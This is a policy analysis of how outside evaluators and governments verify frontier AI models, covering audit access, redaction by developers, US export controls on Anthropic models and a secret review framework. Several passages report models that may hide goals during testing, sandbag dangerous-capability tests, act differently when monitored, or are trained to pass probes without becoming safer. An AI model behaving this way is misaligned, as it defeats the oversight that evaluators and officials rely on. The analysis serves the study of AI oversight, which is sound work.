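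METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Outsiders could not have reached this assessment by using the models.

Documents may not settle a question. METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it later had to leave out had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

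### When a law asks for more than testers can show

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments have begun to ask for proof that testers cannot supply. Their inventory covers 21 laws, bills, guidelines and voluntary schemes. For each, they compare the access that the rule's accepted evidence assumes with the access that independent evaluators such as AISI and METR can routinely get. They place both on a five-step scale:

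1. using the model
2. reading documents about it
3. partial access to its internals
4. full access to its weights, training data and training process
5. inspection by the state under legal powers

They call the difference the "audit gap". A rule is green if evaluators have the access it assumes, amber if contracts and secure computers could close the gap, and red if evaluators do not yet have the necessary access at any scale.

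The paper's main concern is claims that something is absent. A model that hides a goal during testing produces the same results as a model without that goal, so a clean result doesn't show that the goal is absent. Better prompts and longer tests don't help if the model hides the goal every time. Claims that an ability is present are much easier to check, and the paper accepts that ordinary testing can establish them.

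California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier models, shows how the method works:

1. The law requires developers to submit a transparency report on their assessment of catastrophic risk, and to report critical incidents within 15 days.
2. Seth and Sankarapu reason that this report means something only if developers can establish certain facts about their models, such as the absence of early signs that people could lose control of them.
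3. The law accepts the developer's own report and its incident disclosures as evidence.
4. Producing and reviewing that evidence takes use of the model and access to documents, the two lowest steps on the scale.
5. The paper rates the law red, because nobody can verify the facts in step 2 with the access in step 4.

SB-53's red rating does not follow from the paper's own definition. If the accepted evidence needs only the two lowest steps, evaluators either have that access already or could get it by contract, which would make SB-53 green or amber. The paper gives the EU AI Act's article on the most powerful general-purpose models the same access level and rates it amber. Seth and Sankarapu rate SB-53 red only because they switch to comparing the access evaluators have with the access evaluators would need to prove the underlying claim.

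That second comparison is more useful, and it suggests a different problem with SB-53. The law accepts evidence too weak to support the claims the paper attributes to the law. Giving evaluators deeper access would not fix this by itself, because a developer could still comply by submitting its own report.

It is also debatable how much proof the law requires. A rule that a company must describe its risk assessment does not obviously require the company to prove that its model has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu concede that in many such rules, as in other fields, regulators deliberately require a careful process because proof is unattainable.

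Their figures for access are also becoming outdated. They cover what evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and leave out special arrangements. METR had much more access to documents and interviews in its work at Anthropic, although an arrangement between one company and one evaluator isn't routine.

The paper proposes a trial in which a developer makes a narrow claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

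- a probe that recognises such requests
- an experiment that identifies which parts of the model produce the refusal
- a comparison showing that those parts, or the pattern the probe detects, emerged during safety training

An outside verifier sets minimum standards in advance, repeats the work on sealed hardware that keeps the weights secret, and publishes the results, including failures. Seth and Sankarapu think the first kind of evidence, and small versions of the second, are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), but not for the largest frontier models. They acknowledge that a developer could train a model to pass the probe without making it safer.

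They hope for a 72-hour audit by 2028. On 12 June, by Anthropic's account, the company had 90 minutes. But ordinary testing could largely have settled that day's dispute, which was about added risk. The difficulty of showing that something is absent matters more when officials let a model back on the market, because they are then relying on nobody having missed a serious way round the safeguards.

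### Time, staff and computing power

Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer to let US officials examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). AISI could probably finish its hacking tests in that time, since it published results on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is too long to fit.

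A test after release can be much faster if the question is narrow. CAISI or the NSA could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models in hours if they had Amazon's prompts. Finding the worst that an attacker could do with the same technique takes much more work, because the tester has to keep inventing harder requests and can never be sure they have tried the right one. Officials with a day to decide could have had the results of the comparison, but probably not a reliable answer about the worst case.

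According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for its eleven weeks, plus about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work on one question about one company, and the answer still had a wide range. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's whole staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Money may help, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

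Evaluators also need computing power, and the company under test often supplies it. Anthropic gave METR free tokens. After the June dispute, it promised the US government a "significant compute allocation" and technical staff to work alongside the government's testers. This support makes thorough testing possible, but if a test needs ten times the computing power planned, the developer may have to approve the increase.

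### Tests that run out, and models that change

AISI's narrow hacking tasks are now almost too easy to measure the best models' abilities. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. If AISI removes its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the models succeed so often that it cannot estimate how long a task they can complete. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's perfect score on the six longest tasks, solving five of them every time. It solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

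Six tasks are too few to predict much about how a model would do on the next hundred. A model that can solve only 80% of tasks of that length would still solve all six in a random set about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). AISI also has human timings for only a little over a third of its tasks, including few of the longest ones, and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

A test on which a model has reached the top score can still confirm an alarming claim, since the model is at least as good as the hardest task requires. But it can't rank the top models, and US officials needed a ranking in June to support their claim that no other model had surpassed Mythos. Models could also reach the top score on the harder tests that AISI planned, some with active defenders.

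Models also change after testers finish testing them. After its second round of tests on Mythos Preview, AISI noted that large jumps in ability do not always come with a new release. Anthropic replaced part of Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks of launch, so a test of the original safeguards no longer applied to the product that returned in July.

Deeper reviews can lag further behind current models. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, and within a week outsiders were discussing the documentation for Mythos 5.2. Officials should check which version a review covers before applying its findings to the model on sale.

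### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

The model may have suspected a test and still behaved as usual, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often its behaviour changed. The tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour if it suspects a test just as often when it works for real customers. They become misleading if it can tell tests from real work and behaves differently as a result. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

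Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot work out how far to discount a good result.

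A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens some claims much less than others. Amazon's finding holds whether or not Fable 5 suspected a test, because the model did write the exploit. A low score on a hacking test is less reliable evidence, since a model could fail on purpose. Good conduct is the least reliable evidence if the model thinks somebody is grading it.

### Who controls scope, redaction and publication

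CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it signed up more companies in May 2026. On 30 June Anthropic promised government partners wider early access to its models and their safeguards. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but leaves open who decides which models qualify. The administration controls what the public learns, as it showed in June when it halted CAISI's publications.

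METR's terms with Anthropic have changed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the company's August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. The reviewers had seen only the internal report.

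In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR staff access like that of employees. Six of them received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

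METR published its assessment three weeks later, without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it removed this evidence to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's account of what it implies.

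Redaction removed much of METR's best evidence when it had seen a lot, but nothing when it had seen little. The most informative evidence about a frontier developer tends to be what its competitors would most like to read, so deeper access may improve an evaluator's judgement far more than it improves the public record.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in mid-November that it had reached agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

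| Arrangement | Scope | Control over what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Voluntary | The administration decides what CAISI publishes |
| METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| METR's October assessment at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
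| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed with OpenAI for each assessor | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Access is of limited use if the company's claims are too vague to test. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks most of what developers say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague in this way (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence than verify such statements. Apollo proposes making the claims more precise. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists claims that an evaluator inside a company could find false, such as the claim that monitors cover every internal use of its models, which a single unmonitored use would refute.

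### Can an evaluator be independent if the developer can end its access?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. Gyges also notes that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens. It also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and the programme's money came from a funder backed mainly by investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the funder meant the grant for METR but admits that this is unproven.

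These ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company, but they don't show that METR has softened its findings. Its November reports contain some evidence that it hasn't. METR wrote that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, and that the company had removed most of the best evidence. An evaluator that cared mainly about keeping its access would have been tempted to leave both out. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so neither report threatened Anthropic's sales. The relationship would face a much harder test if METR found that Anthropic should withdraw a model.

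Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel METR after publicly announcing the arrangement. It could more easily let the access lapse, answer questions slowly or pick a friendlier evaluator next time. Cotra argues that publishing evidence helps because other scientists can then judge whether an evaluator did a good job. Redaction weakens that protection. A government that relies on such evaluators could require developers to report any reduction in access and the reason for it, so that an evaluator's departure would serve as a warning.

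CAISI is fairly well protected from the companies, because a developer would hesitate to shut out a body whose parent department can take its product off the market. It is much less protected from the administration. Saying in June that the bypass was harmless would have meant contradicting its own superiors. AISI is in a better position to judge both American companies and American officials because it answers to another government, but it too depends on developers for early access.

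### Governments that had to rely on others

Most governments had less evidence than the US and UK governments. When the Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks in April, AISI had not yet published anything, so the Bank could read only Anthropic's own test results.

A foreign government that obtained access could also lose it, as the June order showed. The Economist described Australia as "locked out" of Anthropic's most advanced models. Foreign governments had no part in the decision and could not test the claim behind it once the models were offline.

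A government without access can use another government's results, which makes AISI's published tests valuable, but it cannot choose what the tests cover. AISI tested attacks on simulated company networks, while a central bank would want to know about payment systems and the old software that its country's banks still run.

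## Who should see the evidence, and who should review the decision

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law, which lets officials act privately and immediately, so it did not have to show its evidence to Anthropic, other departments or the public. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models, but its tests are classified, and the White House has refused to publish the rules for carrying it out.

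### What officials had to show under export law

Companies can usually tell from published regulations whether they need a licence to send a product abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly, for example to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department doesn't publish the letters, although public restrictions often follow. The June letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national.

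Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials have to judge the risk unacceptable, but they don't have to prove it to the company first.

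Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the choice of regulation odd, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries and Lutnick applied it to everyone. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking ability gave the bureau some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on these grounds.

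Other departments had no formal say either. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. According to S&P Global, Kessler, who runs the bureau, told the House in July that an is-informed letter does not need their sign-off. One department could therefore take Fable 5 off the market on its own, even though four may review an application to export a single machine.

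Kessler's answer fits the regulation better than it fits the act. The section Lutnick cited allows interim controls on technologies that several departments have identified together through a process that includes public comment. Kessler's reported testimony does not show that the departments had identified AI models this way.

At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier models, but told a Republican who favoured clearer policies that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

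### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick's letter covered sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Giving a foreign engineer there a copy of Fable 5's weights would probably count as a release. But an ordinary customer never receives the weights, only the answers the model produces on Anthropic's computers.

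The bureau has long treated this kind of arrangement as a service. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three are still on its website. The bureau also said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. In January 2026, as Rozenshtein notes, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

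The department could argue that remote access amounts to a release because customers can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. Skilled people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable 5 a release. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a distilled model can be valuable to a competitor even if it reveals nothing about how the original works.

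Rozenshtein raises another theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for building an attack tool. This theory matches the government's stated worry much better. But officials would have to name the controlled items and show that Fable 5's answers help people make them. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter named none. To justify blocking all foreign users, officials would also have to show that the safeguards could not stop such answers. This theory fits the June order best, but it depends on evidence that the administration never published.

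### What a court could review

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. The company argues that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers under the act.

Judges can normally use the Administrative Procedure Act to overturn an agency's decision if the agency had no good reasons or evidence for it, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the relevant parts of that law. A customer can still argue that officials went beyond their powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge could rule on either argument without examining the bypass. For example, the part of the order covering remote use was unlawful if remote use isn't an export and may have been lawful if it is, whether the bypass was harmless or turned Fable 5 into a cyber weapon.

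The government also lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. This makes a short-lived order hard to review in court, however weak the evidence behind it.

Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish a control in a category reserved for newly controlled items. Officials could still keep their tests secret, but the threshold would be public and apply equally to every developer.

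### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the NSA responsible for judging a model's hacking ability. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, which the NSA's director uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under a different law, before the benchmark was due.

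The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is building would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the text places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as a review before public release. The text sets no limit on how long the model may stay with the trusted partners, so a developer and the government could agree to keep it from the public indefinitely.

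The order also doesn't say how to resolve a disagreement between government testers and a developer. If the testers still think a model is dangerous after 30 days, the developer seems free to release it, but would risk the treatment Anthropic got. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which Trump rejected because he feared it would stifle innovation.

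Under the order, officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under a final clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to demand the reasons.

Under the best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the later export controls a stark contradiction of that promise. The controls may be legally consistent with it, because the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers. The distinction matters little to a developer deciding whether to volunteer, because Commerce can restrict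 its model either way.

The framework's design adds to the pressure. Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps pick the early customers, which makes taking part a commercial advantage.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said its AI framework was complete by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

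Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several officials, rather than a single office, share responsibility for the review. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes sense if the results are meant to apply to the product customers get.

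The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, even though theirs is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The reason may be practical, since the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that frontier models need rigorous testing, but that the public should not have to trust an administration that has already retaliated against an AI company. The two sides reached an agreement about the documents in September, but officials still declined to produce the key ones, according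 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came on 30 October, with an index of the 30 records that the government was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists:

| Records | Length | Date | Main reasons for withholding |
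|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 pages | 31 July | National security; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security; confidential customer lists |

Even this bare list shows that officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. Protect Democracy also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority, and the government listed only one, a draft order written nine days before Trump signed the final version. That suggests officials had no separate legal analysis, or at least none they thought the request covered.

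The national security exemption applies only to classified information, but The Next Web reported in August that the framework itself was unclassified. Either that report was wrong or officials classified some of it later. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent judgements. He also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access, and the public could lose its best source of independent tests.

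### What secrecy protects

The case for keeping a bypass secret is strong until the developer has fixed it. If officials had published the prompts in Amazon's report on 12 June, while Fable 5 was still online, anyone could have used them.

Secret tests are also harder to cheat. A developer that knows the tasks can train its model on them. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would want a low score, and could train the model to refuse or fail those tasks without removing the ability. The model might then fall below the threshold for a covered model. A classified benchmark prevents this only if the developer doesn't learn the tasks during testing. A company that runs the model on its own computers may see every prompt the testers send, so the testers need new tasks from time to time, even if the old ones were never made public.

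Another reason, according to a column in Semafor, is that early access gives the government a head start that could help its own cyber operations, which it would want to keep private anyway. The America First Policy Institute similarly defends the framework for giving the government early knowledge of new abilities, which it can use to protect infrastructure. These are real benefits, but they also give the testers a conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that has found a use for a model's hacking skills may prefer that fewer people have the model.

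The Semafor columnist doubts that the government is hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If the columnist is right, publishing the review method would reveal few secrets and let outsiders see how little a favourable review shows about a model's safety.

These reasons justify hiding test questions, working exploits and some intelligence, but not hiding what kind of ability makes a model "covered", how many models the government has reviewed, or what law it relies on.

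### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes it hard to notice an honest mistake. If Commerce wrongly believed that only Fable 5 would answer Amazon's requests, anyone with the prompts could have corrected it. Secrecy also makes it hard to notice when the government has overlooked a harmful capability. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".

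Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also worries that officials could demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Neither is known to have happened, but under the present rules outsiders probably wouldn't find out if it did.

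Large companies are the known beneficiaries of keeping the review framework secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A small developer might learn only after an expensive training run that its model needs a review its rivals had planned for. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading companies may even prefer official discretion to a public law, if they expect to influence the officials who use it.

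The secrecy also hurts an administration that has done nothing wrong. Many people suspected that Commerce acted against Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, and the department has no good way to show that it didn't unless it publishes some evidence.

### Showing part of the evidence

Governments have handled similar problems by publishing the rule and keeping the test secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of encryption export rules, which stated the key lengths that triggered controls while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, or a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. California's failed SB 1047 set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵.

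A developer can calculate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, so it would know whether to expect a review. De Mooy warns that this figure is only a first check, because more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and further training can add abilities with little extra computing power. She would therefore combine the threshold with tests of what the model can do.

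Officials can also seal the evidence and publish a summary. For the June order, the summary could have stated whether government testers had reproduced the bypass, how many other models they had tested with the same requests, and how many of those had produced the same result. Those facts would have answered the main question in dispute and been of no use to attackers. The index of withheld records is a small precedent, since it describes secret documents without revealing their contents.

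A summary is only as reliable as the person who writes it, so someone else should be able to read the full file. Outside experts with security clearances could do this quickly if the government appointed them before it needed them. But the government grants the clearances and could choose people who tend to agree with it. Letting Congress appoint some of the reviewers and publishing how many disagreed with a decision would help.

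The case for secrecy weakens once a developer has fixed a bypass. Security researchers commonly publish the details of a software flaw after its maker has had time to repair it, and Commerce could have done the same with Amazon's prompts when Fable 5 returned in July. Publication would add almost no risk if weaker models give the same answers, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed. If they don't, the prompts could help attackers find variants that the new classifier misses. Cleared reviewers should therefore compare the models' answers before anyone publishes the prompts.

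De Mooy also wants limits on the decision itself. A review would end in one of several fixed outcomes, from full release to restriction under a named law, and officials would have to give written reasons. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. A developer could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She reports that about 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, and the government has never published how it chooses them.

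### Would a disclosure law have closed the gap?

Some places already require or encourage AI developers to disclose the results of safety tests. California and New York do so through state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic has signed it.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | Who sees it | Status in June 2026 |
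|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model; critical incidents within 15 days | The public sees the summary; a state emergency office gets the incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act | A safety plan; serious incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the plan; the state gets the incident reports | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU code | A detailed report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | In use, but the Commission could not impose fines until August |

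None of them would have closed the evidence gap in June, when officials needed to know whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Amazon found the bypass after Anthropic had finished its launch tests. The rules on incidents mostly concern actual harm, stolen weights or a loss of control, so a friendly researcher's discovery of a narrow bypass would probably not have counted as an incident. Even if it had, the deadlines were too long. A 72-hour deadline that started with Amazon's call would have expired two days after Commerce sent its letter.

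The report required by the EU's code would have been the most useful background, because it covers safeguards as well as abilities, but it goes to EU officials. American officials already had comparable information from the Commerce Department's reported pre-launch tests.

All three sets of rules also apply to developers. In June, a rival company made the claim and a government department acted on it, and neither had any duty to disclose its evidence. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill De Mooy mentions, comes closer to addressing the problem. It would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Members of Congress would then at least have learned of the claim from Commerce instead of the press, though they would still have needed someone to test it.

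### A power granted by Congress

Critics of the June order often accept that a government may need to block a model. Amodei had called for such a power, tied to outside assessment, but also wanted protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Officials would have to disclose any action they took under it, courts could review the action, and Congress might be able to override it.

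The think tank would apply these protections whichever law officials use. Otherwise, an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to sending is-informed letters. The think tank describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

Under a law like this, Commerce would have needed a third party's assessment of Amazon's finding before blocking Fable 5. That assessment would have addressed the weakest part of the government's case. Waiting for one could be dangerous if attackers were already using a serious bypass, so the law would need an exception for emergencies. To keep officials from using the exception every time, Congress could make an emergency restriction expire after a few days unless the assessment supported it.

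Court review would help only if judges could examine the evidence, so Congress would have to undo part of the exemption it gave to export controls. An override by Congress is a weaker check because it would be slow, and if it took the form of an ordinary law, the president whose officials had imposed the restriction could veto it.

The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority for testing AI models. The work now falls partly on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and on the Treasury, which knows about threats to banks but has little experience of AI. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing model weights should include free-speech protections, even though courts have not settled whether weights are a form of speech.

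### The case for voluntary testing

Opponents of licensing think developers and the government can cooperate without a new law. Before the June order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that CAISI was already testing models rigorously with developers' consent. It endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with new abilities a few weeks before release, so officials have time to prepare. It warned that any "regulatory choke point" would become a political tool for later administrations.

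Many people think this happened to Anthropic, even though there was no licensing law. Officials could already use export controls to restrict companies, with less disclosure and less judicial review than most proposed licensing statutes would allow. Leaving the law as it is therefore doesn't protect companies from political pressure. A consistent opponent of licensing would also want Congress or the courts to establish that using a model remotely is not an export.

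Testing would then be truly voluntary, which would leave the gaps that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The government would also be collecting sensitive details about many models in one place, which would attract hackers. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered by pointing to his bureau's power to limit the spread of models, so even the administration's voluntary scheme relies on the threat of using that power.

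Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly reply that a licence would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. Commerce had reportedly tested and approved the model, and a formal licensing office could have missed the same bypass. Both camps focus on what happens before a release, but the June decision depended on a claim that arrived two days after the release. Either system could handle such claims by adopting CNAS's proposal that the government test reported jailbreaks, and by sending the results to the developer and the deciding officials.

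## How acting on claims changes what companies report

Government testers can check a bypass only if somebody tells them about it. The people most likely to find one work for AI companies, and they may be less willing to report it after seeing what happened to the last company that reported a danger.

Suppose a developer tells officials that its new model can do something dangerous, and they respond by taking the model off the market. The next developer that finds something similar has a reason to describe it vaguely, tell fewer people or stop looking. If alarming statements instead bring influence over new rules, the next developer has a reason to exaggerate. A company can exaggerate general risks while withholding specific findings. General warnings about AI are easy to make and hard to check, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes both leading developers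 issuing them while filing to sell shares. A precise account of what one model did gives officials much more to act on, so a company that fears punishment is more likely to withhold it.

Companies may send officials too many reports about rivals' models. Suppose a company would gain $50 million in sales if a competitor's model went offline for two weeks, and preparing a report on that model costs $1 million. The report is worth sending if it has more than a 2% chance of getting the model withdrawn, even if the company thinks the flaw is trivial. Officials should still want companies to look for flaws in rivals' models, because some of these reports would describe real dangers that the developer had missed.

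### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may disclose nearly everything about their products, even when no law requires it, if buyers can check the disclosures and treat silence as a bad sign. The same reasoning applies to AI companies and regulators.

In a simple example, three companies have models with low, medium and high risk. Officials who knew the risks would delay the low-risk model by one week, the medium-risk model by six and the high-risk model by eight. If they can't tell the models apart, they delay each by the average, five weeks. Each company knows its own model's risk and can publish test results that anyone can verify, at no cost.

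1. If all three stay silent, each waits five weeks. The low-risk company can cut its wait to one week by publishing, so it does.
2. Officials now know that the two silent companies have medium or high risk, and delay each by seven weeks, the average of six and eight. The medium-risk company publishes to cut its wait to six.
3. Only the high-risk company is still silent, so officials know its risk and delay it by eight weeks.

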